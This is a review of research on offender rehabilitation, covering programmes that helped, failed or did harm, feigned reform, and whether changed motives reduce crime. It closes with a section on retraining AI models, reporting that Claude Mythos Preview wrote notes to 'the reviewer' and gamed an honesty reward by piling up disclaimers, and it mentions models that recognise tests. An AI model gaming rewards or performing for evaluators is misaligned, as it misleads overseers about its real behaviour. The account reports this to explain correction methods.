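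Her evidence on replication is stronger. Project HOPE in Hawaii replaced the uncertain prospect of a long jail term with a short, certain one for each probation violation, such as a failed drug test. A randomised trial found large reductions in drug use and time in custody, and about 160 places adopted similar schemes. Later trials at five other sites found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation.

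City summer jobs for teenagers are her main exception. Several randomised trials found that they reduce contact with the justice system, and violent crime fell by 35% in Boston and 43% in Chicago. But the programmes did not raise later wages or improve schooling overall, and a longer study of two groups found no effect on crime in the second and third years. They are still useful to a city that wants to reduce violence quickly.

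Doleac (2023), in *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*, reviews much of the same field with the more practical aim of finding out which interventions for existing offenders reduce crime and improve welfare. Stevenson cites an earlier article in which Doleac described four randomised trials of intensive supervision, none of which found that it reduced recidivism. Such failures can be useful, because a government that learns of them can supervise people less closely and spend the money on something else.

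*The Case for Optimism* makes a similar point about programmes that agencies have dropped after poor results. It also objects that Stevenson relies too heavily on a survey from 2006, and cites dozens of newer trials with positive findings, including one in Denver in which supportive housing reduced arrests. These trials are useful, but a list of successes does not show how many other programmes failed over the same period. Vital City's *Causal Research* proposes running trials faster and in more places, and investigating why a result fails to repeat, which would do more to answer Stevenson than a longer list of successes.

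Another reply, Marginal Revolution's *Is there Hope for Evidence-Based Policy?* (2024), distinguishes changing people's preferences from changing their constraints. It notes that some of the programmes on Stevenson's list do not mainly change constraints or incentives, so their failure does not suggest that measures that do would also fail. Project HOPE is a problem for this view, because it changed incentives directly and its results still failed to replicate.

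Therapeutic communities may be a better test of Stevenson's argument. They occupy most of a person's day for months, and the Amity trial followed the men for five years, long enough for many short-lived benefits to fade. Beaudry and colleagues want researchers to prioritise further trials of these programmes and of treatment that continues after release. If larger trials run by ordinary prison staff found the same reduction in reoffending as the first two, it would be hard to maintain that people always return to their old behaviour.

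## Programmes that did harm and reform that was feigned

Most of the programmes covered so far helped a little or made no detectable difference, but a few seem to have made people worse. Reform can also be feigned, meaning that assessors see good conduct or professed change that does not last. The two problems can occur together, because a course may teach people to sound reformed without changing their offending.

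### Two attempts to keep boys out of trouble

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study began in Massachusetts in 1935 and aimed to prevent delinquency rather than treat convicted offenders. Its participants were 506 underprivileged boys aged 5 to 13 (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). The researchers chose at random which boys would get help. They did not rely on volunteers, and they included well-behaved boys as well as difficult ones (McCord, 1990, *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*). The help included family guidance and medical and academic assistance, which *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (McCord and McCord, 1959) describes as common practice in welfare work.

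Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in crime between the two groups. Joan McCord traced nearly all the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties. Northeastern University reports that the men who had received help were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to have become alcoholic or mentally ill, and to have died before 35.

Because the assignment was random, a selection effect is an unlikely explanation for this result. Chance is a more plausible one, because McCord compared the groups on many outcomes and could have used cut-offs other than "two or more crimes". The other bad outcomes also suggest harm, but they are not independent, since a man who drinks heavily is also more likely to fall ill and die young.

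Each boy received a package of help, so the main comparison does not show which part did the harm. Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin later found much of the harm among boys whom the programme had sent to summer camp more than once, which suggests that boys at the camps encouraged each other to misbehave. This explanation is plausible, but staff did not choose at random who went to camp.

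Scared Straight tried to deter teenagers from crime by frightening them rather than helping them. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving visiting teenagers an aggressive account of prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, and more than 30 places copied the programme.

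The documentary had no comparison group. In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) found nine American trials of prison visits that had one, and could combine the results of seven. The average odds ratio for offending was 1.72 (confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). If 40% of teenagers would offend without a visit, that ratio implies that 53% would offend after one (range 43% to 64%).

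The worst result came from New Jersey, where 41% of the visitors committed new offences, compared with 11% of the others. But three of the eleven participating agencies had not followed the random assignment. Leaving that trial out lowers the average odds ratio to 1.47, which is still statistically significant. The largest trial, of 227 young people in Michigan, had an odds ratio of only 1.05, although it excluded those who failed to turn up. Small trials may therefore have exaggerated the harm, just as they can exaggerate a benefit. Still, all seven odds ratios were above 1, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times if the visits had no effect.

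Petrosino and colleagues doubted that the most brutal presentations provoke the behaviour they are meant to deter, because one of the largest harmful effects came from a 1967 trial of reformatory tours with no presentation at all. Teenagers may not believe the threat, but that would explain a lack of benefit better than an increase in crime. The harm is much better established than its cause, because none of the trials collected the data needed to test such explanations.

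One of the trials, in California, also shows that judging a programme by participants' professed attitudes can be misleading. The boys who took part did better than the comparison group on all eight measures of attitude, which covered subjects such as crime, school and the police. But 81% of them were arrested within a year, compared with 67% of the comparison group, although this difference was not statistically significant on its own.

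When these results came out, officials ended the evaluation but kept the programme. The producer of the original documentary has since objected that the trials are all old and that today's programmes are very different. That may be true, but nobody had published a randomised trial of the newer versions when Petrosino and colleagues updated their review.

### Treatment for sex offenders

The evidence of harm is weaker for the Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme, which prisons in England and Wales ran for many years. Groups of eight men spent about 180 hours on cognitive behavioural work. For much of that time they challenged the thoughts behind their offences, gave accounts of their crimes that matched the victims' statements, and did exercises meant to increase empathy for victims.

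Mews, Di Bella and Purver (2017), in *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme*, compared 2,562 men who started the programme with 13,219 sex offenders who did not. They matched the groups on 87 factors and followed the men for an average of 8.2 years after release. Among the treated men, 10.0% committed another proven sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the matched group. For offences involving indecent images of children, the figures were 4.4% and 2.9%. Other reoffending rates were similar.

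Two extra reoffenders per hundred would mean about 50 men across the whole treated group. Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2017) cautioned that the result did not mean the courses had made all the treated men more dangerous, since the great majority were not convicted of another sexual offence.

The treated men may have been a greater risk from the start, and the programme may not have made any of them more dangerous. Programme staff gave priority to men who showed signs of deviant sexual interests, which may be the best predictor of sexual reoffending, and Mews and colleagues had little data on those interests.

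Mews and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden difference would have to be. If some unmeasured trait raised both the odds of entering treatment and the odds of reoffending by 48%, the apparent harm would no longer be statistically significant. To make the results compatible with a true benefit of two percentage points, the trait would have to raise both odds by 122%. Deviant sexual interests could easily have an effect of 48%, but 122% seems unlikely for any trait once the groups have been matched on past offences and much else. So the study is only modest evidence that the programme did harm, but fairly good evidence that it did not do much good.

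If the harm was real, the group sessions could have contributed to it. Men who hear others describe similar crimes may come to see their own as normal, or men in a group may swap contacts and sources of illegal material. The rise in image offences is consistent with such swapping, but the study had no data on what the men said to each other. Another criticism is that empathy exercises and detailed confessions have little to do with what makes men reoffend, which would explain why the course failed to help but not why it would increase reoffending.

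The men who went on to an extended programme had a sexual reoffending rate of 17.5%, against 10.0% in their matched group. More treatment may have done more harm, but selection is at least as good an explanation, since prisons chose men for the extended programme partly because of their deviant interests.

Randomised trials would avoid this problem, but there have been few. The best known is California's Sex Offender Treatment and Evaluation Project (SOTEP). Marques and colleagues reported no treatment effect in 2005, and critics blamed a detailed manual that left therapists little freedom to adapt the treatment to each man. The Cochrane Collaboration, which summarises medical and social research, reviewed randomised trials in 2012 and also found no difference in sexual reoffending.

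Reviews that include non-randomised studies have been more favourable. Several meta-analyses by Karl Hanson, Friedrich Lösel, Martin Schmucker and their colleagues found that treated men reoffended less. Mews and colleagues point out that one of these reviews shared only two studies with the Cochrane review and also covered adolescents, who tend to respond better. That review found weaker effects for programmes that were run in prisons or used only group sessions, and the English course did both. MMU PERU's *Sexual offender treatment programmes*, a summary of a 2017 review, concludes that there are too few strong studies to establish cause.

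*Sex Offender Treatment Programs in Canadian Prisons* (Hargrove and Gorey, 2026) gives the most optimistic recent estimate. It combined nine studies of 3,568 men, most of which followed the men for more than a decade. Treated men's risk of sexual reoffending was 0.40 times that of untreated men (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.56). If 8% of untreated men reoffended, just over 3% of treated men would.

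None of the nine studies was randomised, so the men who took treatment may already have been less likely to reoffend. Hargrove and Gorey call their result strong evidence that such programmes may be highly effective, but that is too generous given how the studies chose their comparison groups. The Canadian programmes may also have been better than the English one, since they had good funding and highly trained staff until the federal prison service closed them in 2010 and replaced them with cheaper ones.

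The question will be difficult to settle because recorded sexual reoffending is rare. A trial would need about 3,200 men in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reoffending rates of 8% and 10%. A trial of a few hundred men that finds no effect could easily have missed a useful benefit or a harm as large as the one in England.

### Oak Ridge and the treatment of psychopathic men

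Therapeutic communities produced some of the best results in trials of prison programmes, but one became the most famous case of treatment that backfired. It ran in the 1960s and 1970s at Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Its leaders had high hopes of helping psychopaths, people with a personality disorder marked by callousness, deceit, lack of remorse and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which rates 20 traits for a maximum score of 40.

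The patients spent up to 80 hours a week in treatment and largely ran it themselves, with little supervision. They could not drop out. Some took LSD, alcohol and other drugs that were supposed to break down their defences. Groups of naked men spent up to two weeks in a "total encounter capsule", where they were fed through tubes in the wall.

Many people admired the programme at the time. A Canadian government report, which Thornton and Blud quote, said that it treated psychopaths "with success". Harris and Rice, who worked at the institution, recall that despite its fame and many testimonials, the programme had never been soundly evaluated.

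They eventually carried one out. Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992), in *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme with similar men who had not, most of whom had gone to prison instead. They matched the groups on age, criminal history and the offence that had brought them in, and followed the men for more than ten years on average. The table gives the share who committed a new violent offence.

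| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men | 77% | 55% |
| Other men | 22% | 39% |

An average over all the treated men would have hidden two large and opposite differences. Rice and colleagues suggested that the programme had taught psychopathic men social skills without giving them any concern for others. A man who learns to recognise what other people feel can use that skill to comfort or exploit them. On this account, psychopathic and other patients learned much the same skills but used them differently.

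This explanation was speculative, though appealing. Reconviction records show who was violent again, but not what he had learned or whether he used it to commit the crime. *Psychopathy Treatment and the Stigma of Yesterday's Research* (Larsen, 2019) also reports that there were only 46 treated and 46 untreated psychopathic men, so the difference of 22 percentage points amounts to about ten people.

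Larsen's main objection is that Oak Ridge did not test ordinary treatment. Former patients sued, and in 2017 a Canadian judge found in their favour and compared what they went through to torture. One of them, Jim Motherall, said that when he left in 1976 he could not control his anger at the staff. Perhaps the programme made men violent by mistreating them, without teaching them anything.

Mistreatment alone does not explain why the other treated men did better than their comparison group, but the psychopathic patients may have had a harsher time. Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, note that staff more often put them in seclusion or sent them to a disciplinary programme, and that men who received these punishments were more likely to reoffend. Nobody seems to have checked whether the harm remains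 after adjusting for the punishments. The result would be hard to interpret anyway, because the most dangerous men may have been punished most.

The closest thing to a second finding of harm comes from a 2000 study by Hare and colleagues. They followed 278 men in seven English prisons, some of whom took short courses in anger management and social skills. Overall psychopathy scores made no difference to how the courses worked. But among men who scored high on the interpersonal and emotional traits, such as charm and lack of remorse, 86% of those who took the courses were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59% of those who did not.

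This pattern fits the theory that treatment taught manipulation, but Skeem and colleagues point out that it also appeared for education and job training. A vocational course seems unlikely to teach a man to exploit people, so the men who signed up for prison activities may already have differed from those who did not.

Later research on treating psychopathy is more encouraging, though much of it is weak. Randall Salekin reviewed 42 studies in 2002 and found that about 62% of psychopathic patients benefited on average. Most of those studies had no comparison group, and many measured things like empathy or anxiety rather than crime. Skeem and colleagues followed 871 psychiatric patients who were not in the criminal justice system, 72 of them psychopathic. The psychopathic patients seemed as likely as the others to become less violent with enough treatment.

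Olver's *Treatment of psychopathic offenders* describes a small Canadian comparison with more mixed results. Researchers matched 32 psychopathic men who had completed a violence reduction programme with 32 who had received no treatment. The treated men were reconvicted about as often, but their new sentences were nearly half as long in total, which suggests that their new crimes were less serious.

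Programmes of this kind target a man's drinking, his friends and his habit of solving problems with violence. Staff manage his callousness rather than try to change it. None of these studies proves that the approach works, but together with the peculiarities of Oak Ridge they leave little reason to think that treatment in general makes psychopathic men worse.

### Whether good conduct in treatment predicts conduct after release

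Therapists and parole boards have to judge a man partly by how he behaves in front of them. In 1999, Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree published a study of imprisoned sex offenders in an Ontario treatment programme. They scored each man's behaviour in treatment from his prison file, then divided the men into four groups by splitting them at the midpoint on both psychopathy and treatment behaviour. After an average of 32 months, men with high psychopathy scores who had behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely to have seriously reoffended as the men in the other three groups combined.

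Seto and Barbaree reasoned that these men were skilled manipulators who could impress their therapists in prison and find victims after release. If that were right, a parole board should treat a psychopathic man's good performance in treatment as a reason for suspicion.

In 2005 Barbaree extended the follow-up to just over five years, used fuller criminal records, and found that the earlier result had practically disappeared. Among the men with high scores, 34% of those who had behaved well committed a new violent offence, compared with 30% of those who had behaved badly.

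The original study had also counted a man as high in psychopathy if he scored 15 or more out of 40, far below the usual threshold for a diagnosis. In 2006 Calvin Langton and colleagues expanded the sample to 418 men and raised the cut-off to 25. Psychopathic men who had behaved badly in treatment sexually reoffended at about twice the rate of the other groups, so good behaviour was now a favourable sign.

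Jan Looman and colleagues studied a different group, 99 high-risk sex offenders in another Ontario programme. Therapists' views of how much progress a psychopathic man had made did not predict whether he reoffended. A separate judgement of whether his risk had fallen by the end of treatment may have been more useful. Of the 20 psychopathic men whose risk was judged to have fallen, 30% committed a new violent offence, compared with 50% of the other 22. With so few men, this difference could easily be due to chance.

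Olver reads these studies as showing a gradual move from pessimism to cautious hope. They also show how much a striking result can depend on one cut-off and one set of records. Good conduct in treatment does not seem to be a warning sign, even in psychopathic men, but it is not strong evidence of reform either. Some of it may reflect motivation a man had before treatment, and some may last only while staff are watching.

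The fear that psychopaths fool parole boards has persisted even though the 1999 finding did not hold up. The manual for Hare's checklist warns that many of them feign progress in treatment, win release and go straight back to crime. Larsen objects that this is anecdote, and that the manual dismisses Salekin's review. Stephen Porter and colleagues did find in 2009 that psychopathic prisoners in Canada were more likely than others to win conditional release, but this does not prove that they learned in treatment how to fool parole boards.

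Ordinary prisoners have reasons to feign reform too, like the lifers who had to persuade a parole board to release them. Mews and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that manipulative men joined the English sex offender programme because they thought it would help them get out. If so, part of the apparent harm came from the kind of men who joined rather than from the programme itself.

### What passing an assessment is worth

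Teaching people to pass an assessment makes a pass less informative, even if it does nothing to make them more dangerous. Suppose that 200 prisoners come up for assessment and 60% of them, or 120, have really reformed. The assessment passes 95% of the reformed and 50% of the unreformed:

- 114 of the 120 reformed men pass.
- 40 of the 80 unreformed men pass.
- Of the 154 men who pass, 114 have reformed, which is 74%.

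Before the assessment, a parole board that knows nothing else about a man can be 60% confident that he has reformed. A pass raises that to 74%, so the assessment is useful.

Now suppose the prison introduces a course that doesn't reform anyone but teaches unreformed men what assessors want to hear, so that 90% of them pass. The number of unreformed men who pass rises from 40 to 72. Of the 186 men who now pass, 114 (61%) are reformed, so the board learns almost nothing from a pass. But the pass rate has risen from 77% to 93%, and a governor who judged the course by that rate would think it a success.

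A course can also do some real good and still have this effect. Suppose it reforms 20 of the 80 unreformed men and coaches the other 60:

| | No course | Coaching only | Reform and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed men, out of 200 | 120 | 120 | 140 |
| Reformed men who pass | 114 | 114 | 133 |
| Unreformed men who pass | 40 | 72 | 54 |
| Share of passes that are genuine | 74% | 61% | 71% |

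The last column has more reformed men than before, but a pass is slightly weaker evidence of reform than it was without the course. If the board releases everyone who passes, it will release 54 unreformed men instead of 40.

These percentages are invented, and in practice nobody can directly count how many people have reformed. The example does not depend on psychopathy or deliberate deceit, since a man may sincerely repeat what the course taught him and find after release that it makes no difference to what he does. The same difficulty arises with AI models that recognise when they are being tested.

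An assessor can reduce the problem by relying on evidence that is harder to rehearse, such as how a man behaves over several years with staff who have no say in his release. To find out whether the assessment still works, a prison service has to check whether people who passed reoffend less after release than people who failed. It has to repeat the check whenever the course changes, because an assessment that worked on untreated prisoners may not work on men who have spent 180 hours learning its vocabulary.

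## Whether changed motives are what reduces offending

Parole boards try to find out whether a prisoner's motives have changed, since someone who no longer wants to steal should stay honest when nobody is watching. But people also stop offending without their motives changing, and a programme that reduces crime may work that way.

### Five reasons one man might stop stealing

A programme can change what a person wants, what he believes about crime, how well he controls himself, what opportunities he has, or how much he fears being caught. If a 28-year-old who steals from parked vans gets a warehouse job and stops stealing, any of these five changes could explain it.

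| What changed | Why he stops | When he would probably steal again |
|---|---|---|
| What he wants | He would rather earn his money, and stealing no longer appeals to him | Perhaps never, even if he lost the job |
| What he believes about crime | Thieves empty a workmate's van, and he stops thinking that theft hurts only insurance companies | If he found another excuse |
| His self-control | Getting up at five has taught him to plan ahead and drink less | When he is drunk, tired or angry |
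| His opportunities | He is at work when he used to steal, and he has wages | Soon after the job ended |
| His fear of being caught | A conviction would now cost him the job | When he was sure nobody would find out, or had no job to lose |

His record looks the same under each of these explanations for as long as he keeps the job, and several of them may be true at once. The job may also have played no part in his stopping, since most of the repeat offenders in the Norwegian study of new jobs had largely stopped offending before they started work.

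Most research in this area measures beliefs, which are easier to ask about than wants. Juarez and Howard (2018), in *Assessing offender change over treatment*, describe a questionnaire that prison and probation staff use in New South Wales. Respondents agree or disagree with 46 statements, such as "Stealing to survive is understandable". A man can reject that statement and still want to steal. Other statements are about whether he expects to commit crimes in future. These are closer to motive, but they are also the ones a man hoping for parole has most reason to answer in whatever way helps his case.

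### What would count as evidence

To show that a programme works by changing motives (what statisticians call mediation), researchers need evidence that it changes them, that people whose motives change offend less, and that the programme's effect on offending shrinks once the analysis accounts for the change.

Banse, Koppehele-Gossel and colleagues (2013), in *Pro-Criminal Attitudes, Intervention, and Recidivism*, point out that a course can seem to reduce crime by changing attitudes when it doesn't. Men's attitudes may improve because of age or prison itself. The course may only teach them to give better answers, or it may reduce crime through another part, such as help with drinking.

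Suppose a prison randomly assigns 100 men to a course and 100 to a comparison group. Attitudes improve in 60 of the men on the course and 30 of the others. Later, 30 of the men who took the course reoffend, compared with 40 of those who did not. These totals fit two very different explanations:

| Reoffenders | Course | No course |
|---|---|---|
| If attitudes do all the work: men who improved | 10 of 60 | 5 of 30 |
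| If attitudes do all the work: other men | 20 of 40 | 35 of 70 |
| If attitudes do nothing: men who improved | 18 of 60 | 12 of 30 |
| If attitudes do nothing: other men | 12 of 40 | 28 of 70 |

If the course reduces reoffending only by improving more men's attitudes, then one in six of the men whose attitudes improve will reoffend, as will half of those whose attitudes don't, whether or not they took the course. If attitudes have no effect on reoffending, then 30% of the men on the course will reoffend and 40% of the comparison group will, whether or not their attitudes improve. A researcher who reports only that the course improved attitudes and reduced reoffending has not shown which explanation is correct.

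Even the pattern in the top half of the table would not prove that improved attitudes reduce offending, because the prison randomized only who took the course. The men whose attitudes improved may also be the ones who gave up drinking, and that could account for any drop in their offending.

### Whether a change in attitudes predicts less crime

Programmes aimed at antisocial thinking seem to reduce reoffending. Walters (2025), in *The effect of direct interventions for antisocial cognition on recidivism*, combined seven studies that compared such a programme with no treatment or the usual treatment. The average odds ratio was about 0.65, close to Landenberger and Lipsey's figure for cognitive behavioural programmes in general. But only two of the seven measured participants' thinking before and after the programme. Those participants' scores improved, but this does not show that the improvement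 is why fewer of them reoffended.

Landenberger and Lipsey found that programmes with more moral content did not do better, though they might be expected to if changed beliefs were what reduced offending. According to Banse and colleagues, moral reasoning modules made no difference to how well a programme worked, and programmes with victim empathy modules did worse. This is only a hint that changed beliefs are not what reduces offending, because those programmes may have differed from the rest in other ways.

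People with pro-criminal attitudes reoffend more, with a correlation that is typically about 0.20. The correlation would be about that size if half of a group held such attitudes and 50% of them reoffended, compared with 30% of the other half. Two English studies of more than 3,000 sex offenders each found no such link, but so few of the men were reconvicted in the two years the studies covered that a modest link would have been hard to detect.

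It is much less clear that improving a person's attitudes makes him less likely to reoffend. Banse and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of programmes that targeted pro-criminal attitudes. Attitudes usually improved, but half the studies had no control group, and none had published how each person's change in attitude related to his later offending. Two studies came close to reporting this. In the first, of 372 Swedish prisoners, men who completed a course were reconvicted less often than dropouts, but according to unpublished figures from its author, changes in attitude did not predict who was reconvicted. In the second, in London, the men who reoffended after completing a course had improved their attitudes more than those who did not reoffend, though only 43 men had completed it.

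Mark Howard and Gerard van Doorn ran a much larger test in New South Wales, which Palo Alto University's *Self-Reported anti-social attitudes may not be a valid indicator of risk* summarises. They had questionnaires from 1,858 people, about half of them in custody, from before and after treatment. Some attitude scores predicted reoffending, whether measured before or after treatment, and average scores improved a good deal. But the amount a person's scores improved did not predict whether he reoffended.

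Measurement error could hide a real effect, because the difference between two scores contains the error in both. People who take this questionnaire twice get total scores that correlate at 0.82. If scores before and after treatment correlated at 0.6, the reliability of the difference would be (0.82 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.55. A true correlation of 0.20 between change and reoffending would then appear as about 0.15. With 1,858 people, researchers should still detect that easily, so measurement error alone is unlikely to hide a real effect unless the effect is very small.

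A likelier explanation is that people adjust their answers to the situation. Juarez and Howard followed 139 men through two consecutive courses. Average scores improved by the end of one course, then worsened by 2.2 points out of 46 before the next began. Gradual loss of what the men had learned did not explain this rebound. Men may give better answers at the end of a course because they want parole or like the therapist. Some of the change may be real but brief. In an earlier study that Howard and van Doorn cite, men who reoffended and men who did not both reported less anger by the end of treatment, but only those who did not reoffend still reported less anger at a later follow-up.

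Newer results are more mixed. Juarez and Howard (2022), in *Self-Reported Change in Antisocial Attitudes and Reoffending*, studied 2,337 men convicted of violence. Improved attitudes to violence and weaker intentions to offend predicted less reoffending overall, but no measure of improvement predicted less violence. *Assessment and Modification of General Criminal Attitudes* followed men with a history of sexual offending for an average of 14 years after release, and found that those whose attitudes improved in treatment committed fewer violent and other offences, even after adjusting for their initial attitudes and risk. The long follow-up strengthens this result somewhat, because more of the men had time to reoffend. But the men who changed most may have been the most determined to stay out of prison even before treatment.

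Removing an offender's excuses may not always help. A thief needs an excuse if he believes in obeying the law, but some of the most active offenders may never have cared about the law and so have few excuses to remove. Banse and colleagues also discuss Maruna's worry that a man who accepts full blame may conclude that he is bad by nature, which is close to the condemnation script of people who go on offending.

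### Becoming a Man

The Chicago programme Becoming a Man had large effects at first but almost none on later groups. In its opening exercise, one boy holds a ball and another has 30 seconds to get it from him. Almost everyone tries force. The leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boy holding it usually says he would have handed it over.

Staff teach the boys to check what situation they are in before reacting. A shouted order might be a real threat on the street, but a teacher who shouts at a boy to sit down is not challenging his reputation. Staff don't tell the boys that fighting is wrong, because in their neighbourhoods a boy who never fights back may become a target.

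*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) reports two randomised trials of the programme, with 2,740 and 2,064 young people. Participants' total arrests fell by 28–35% during the programme. In the first trial, the effect on arrests did not last after it ended, although participants were more likely to finish high school. The researchers had no later arrest data for the second trial.

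In the second trial, the researchers tested how 490 of the boys responded to provocation. Each boy had $10 and heard over a walkie-talkie that another pupil had taken $6 of it. He could then take money from the other pupil, who was fictitious. In the simplest version of the game, comparison boys took about a second to decide, and boys in the programme took about 80% longer, but the two groups took similar amounts of money. The programme seems to have made boys slower to react without making them less willing to retaliate, which one would not expect if it had made them generally kinder.

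Heller and colleagues then estimated how much of the fall in arrests came from slower decisions. Across all versions of the game, the programme raised decision time by 0.33 on a logarithmic scale. Among comparison boys, each additional unit on that scale was associated with 0.17 fewer arrests. Multiplying the two gives about 0.056, a third of the programme's total effect of 0.17 fewer arrests per boy.

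This is a rare attempt to test both whether a programme changes a mechanism and whether that change reduces crime, but the result is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the link between decision time and arrests runs from 0.37 fewer arrests to 0.03 more, so slower decisions might explain all of the effect or none of it. Decision speed was also not randomly assigned, and cautious boys may differ from impulsive ones in many other ways. The same method suggested that perseverance, social skills and having an adult to talk to at school explained little of the effect, although fewer than half the boys had completed the survey measuring them.

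The benefits of such training can last after it ends. A third trial tested a similar course in Chicago's juvenile detention centre, together with better-educated staff and rewards for good behaviour. The combined programme lowered the share of boys who returned to the centre by 21% over the 18 months after release.

### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The best evidence on lasting change comes from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) followed 999 men involved in crime and violence, whose average age was 25. Each man was assigned by public draw to receive eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy leaders, most of them former fighters or criminals, taught the men to plan ahead and handle anger, and encouraged them to see themselves as ordinary members of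 society instead of outcasts.

The table shows how much each group differed from the men who received neither, in standard deviations of an index of antisocial behaviour. Negative numbers mean less antisocial behaviour.

| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The effect of therapy with cash was statistically significant at every follow-up. The effect of therapy alone was significant after a month and narrowly missed significance after ten years. By then, men who had received neither reported 1.8 thefts or robberies every two weeks, and men who had received therapy, with or without cash, reported about one fewer. Nearly all the benefit was among the quarter of men who were most antisocial at the start.

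After one year, the effects of therapy seemed to fade unless the men also received cash. The grants had raised incomes for only a few months, and most of the men's small businesses had failed, so higher earnings could not explain the difference. Blattman and colleagues proposed that the money gave the men time to practise what they had learned in therapy. A man who can pay for food and a room for a few months can keep practising, where otherwise he might have to steal. The cash would then work like the "booster" sessions that some therapists offer after a course ends.

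The ten-year results make that explanation less certain, because at that point therapy alone did almost as well as therapy with cash. The apparent fading after one year may have been chance, since the effects of therapy alone at one year and ten years did not differ significantly.

After ten years, the men who had received both therapy and cash were more patient than the comparison group on a measure that included games for real money. There was also weaker evidence that they had better self-control. But the groups barely differed on the index of identity and values. The small differences went in opposite directions for therapy alone and therapy with cash, and could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against the theory that people stop offending because they take on a new identity, since the therapy tried to give the men one. It is not decisive, because the index was a rough measure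 that combined attitudes to crime with things like dress and group activities, and the trial was not designed to isolate why the therapy worked.

All the crime figures come from the men themselves, and those who received therapy might have learned from it what to say. After the one-year survey, Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of the men and found no sign that those who had received therapy were hiding more than the others. The men also reported little change in the values that the therapy had stressed, which would be odd if they were just repeating its lessons.

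### Jobs, medication and mental exercises

A Norwegian study by Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues suggests that opportunity matters too. Courts there assign criminal cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges send more people to prison than others, which allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of prison itself. Prison reduced reoffending, mainly among men who had not been working beforehand, and those men became more likely to join job training and find work. Fear of returning to prison is a weaker explanation, because men with a job to lose should feel it at least as much. But the study does not rule out that prison also changed the men's habits or outlook.

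Medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) may reduce crime without any attempt at moral reform. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues used Swedish registers to compare people with ADHD with themselves at different times, and found less crime in periods when they were taking medication. ADHD can make people impulsive, and the drugs may help them pause before acting, which doesn't require them to change their minds about whether stealing is wrong. Some people may take their medication more regularly when their lives are already going well, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit.

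Training in mental skills such as reading other people's emotions or intentions may have a similar effect. *Reducing antisocial behavior through cognitive training*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies, found that such training reduced antisocial behaviour in controlled trials by 0.36 standard deviations. An effect of that size means the average trained person would behave better than about 64% of untrained people. But the studies had only 601 participants in total, so small-study effects may well have inflated the average. Antisocial behaviour is also broader than crime.

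### How far to rely on reforming motives

There is little evidence that rehabilitation programmes work by changing motives, though it is reasonable for them to try. People with pro-criminal attitudes reoffend somewhat more, and programmes improve the attitudes that participants report. But studies disagree about whether the people whose attitudes improve most offend less afterwards, and none has shown that this improvement accounts for a programme's effect on crime. The evidence that programmes work by slowing people's reactions and improving their self-control is slightly stronger, mainly because it comes from randomised trials, but it is also incomplete.

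Motives may still matter. The research on young offenders' values and on new fathers suggests that people who desist may well do so because they want something different, even if a 20-session course can rarely change what they want.

Banse and colleagues propose a practical way to test what a course contributes. Almost everyone would take it, but each person would miss one module chosen at random. If the men who missed the module on attitudes reoffended no more than the men who missed other modules, the prison could replace it. The study would need many participants but would not deny anyone treatment.

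Until someone runs such a trial, it would be risky to withdraw support from a man because his motives seem to have changed. If a job, a prescription or supervision is keeping him from offending, he may start again when it ends. New habits may also need practice before they can last through a difficult period. The Liberian results suggest that support need not be permanent, since many of the men were still committing fewer crimes ten years after an eight-week course, without any measurable change in their values.

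## What retraining does to AI systems that have misbehaved

Developers who correct an AI model, like people who evaluate a prison course, worry that better conduct may not last in situations that nobody tested. Developers can run cleaner experiments, though, because they can copy a model, train each copy differently and compare the results.

A developer whose model misbehaves has three main options:

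- Fine-tune the same model further. This adds a correction on top of whatever the model has already learned.
- Return to a checkpoint, a saved copy from earlier in the model's training, and resume from there. This discards everything the model learned after that point, good and bad.
- Train the successor differently. This leaves the existing model as it is.

Suppose a model learns to cheat at coding tasks on day 40 of its training, and its developer notices on day 43. The developer could fine-tune the model by training the day-43 version on examples of honest work. Or it could return to a checkpoint, such as the copy from day 39, which had not yet learned to cheat, and repeat the training from there with different tasks. A developer who noticed only after releasing the model might fine-tune it and change the tasks for the next model.

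### Going back three days

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, undid part of its training of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by piling up disclaimers. Staff discarded three days of reinforcement learning, resumed from a checkpoint saved before either habit appeared, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not relearn the habits.

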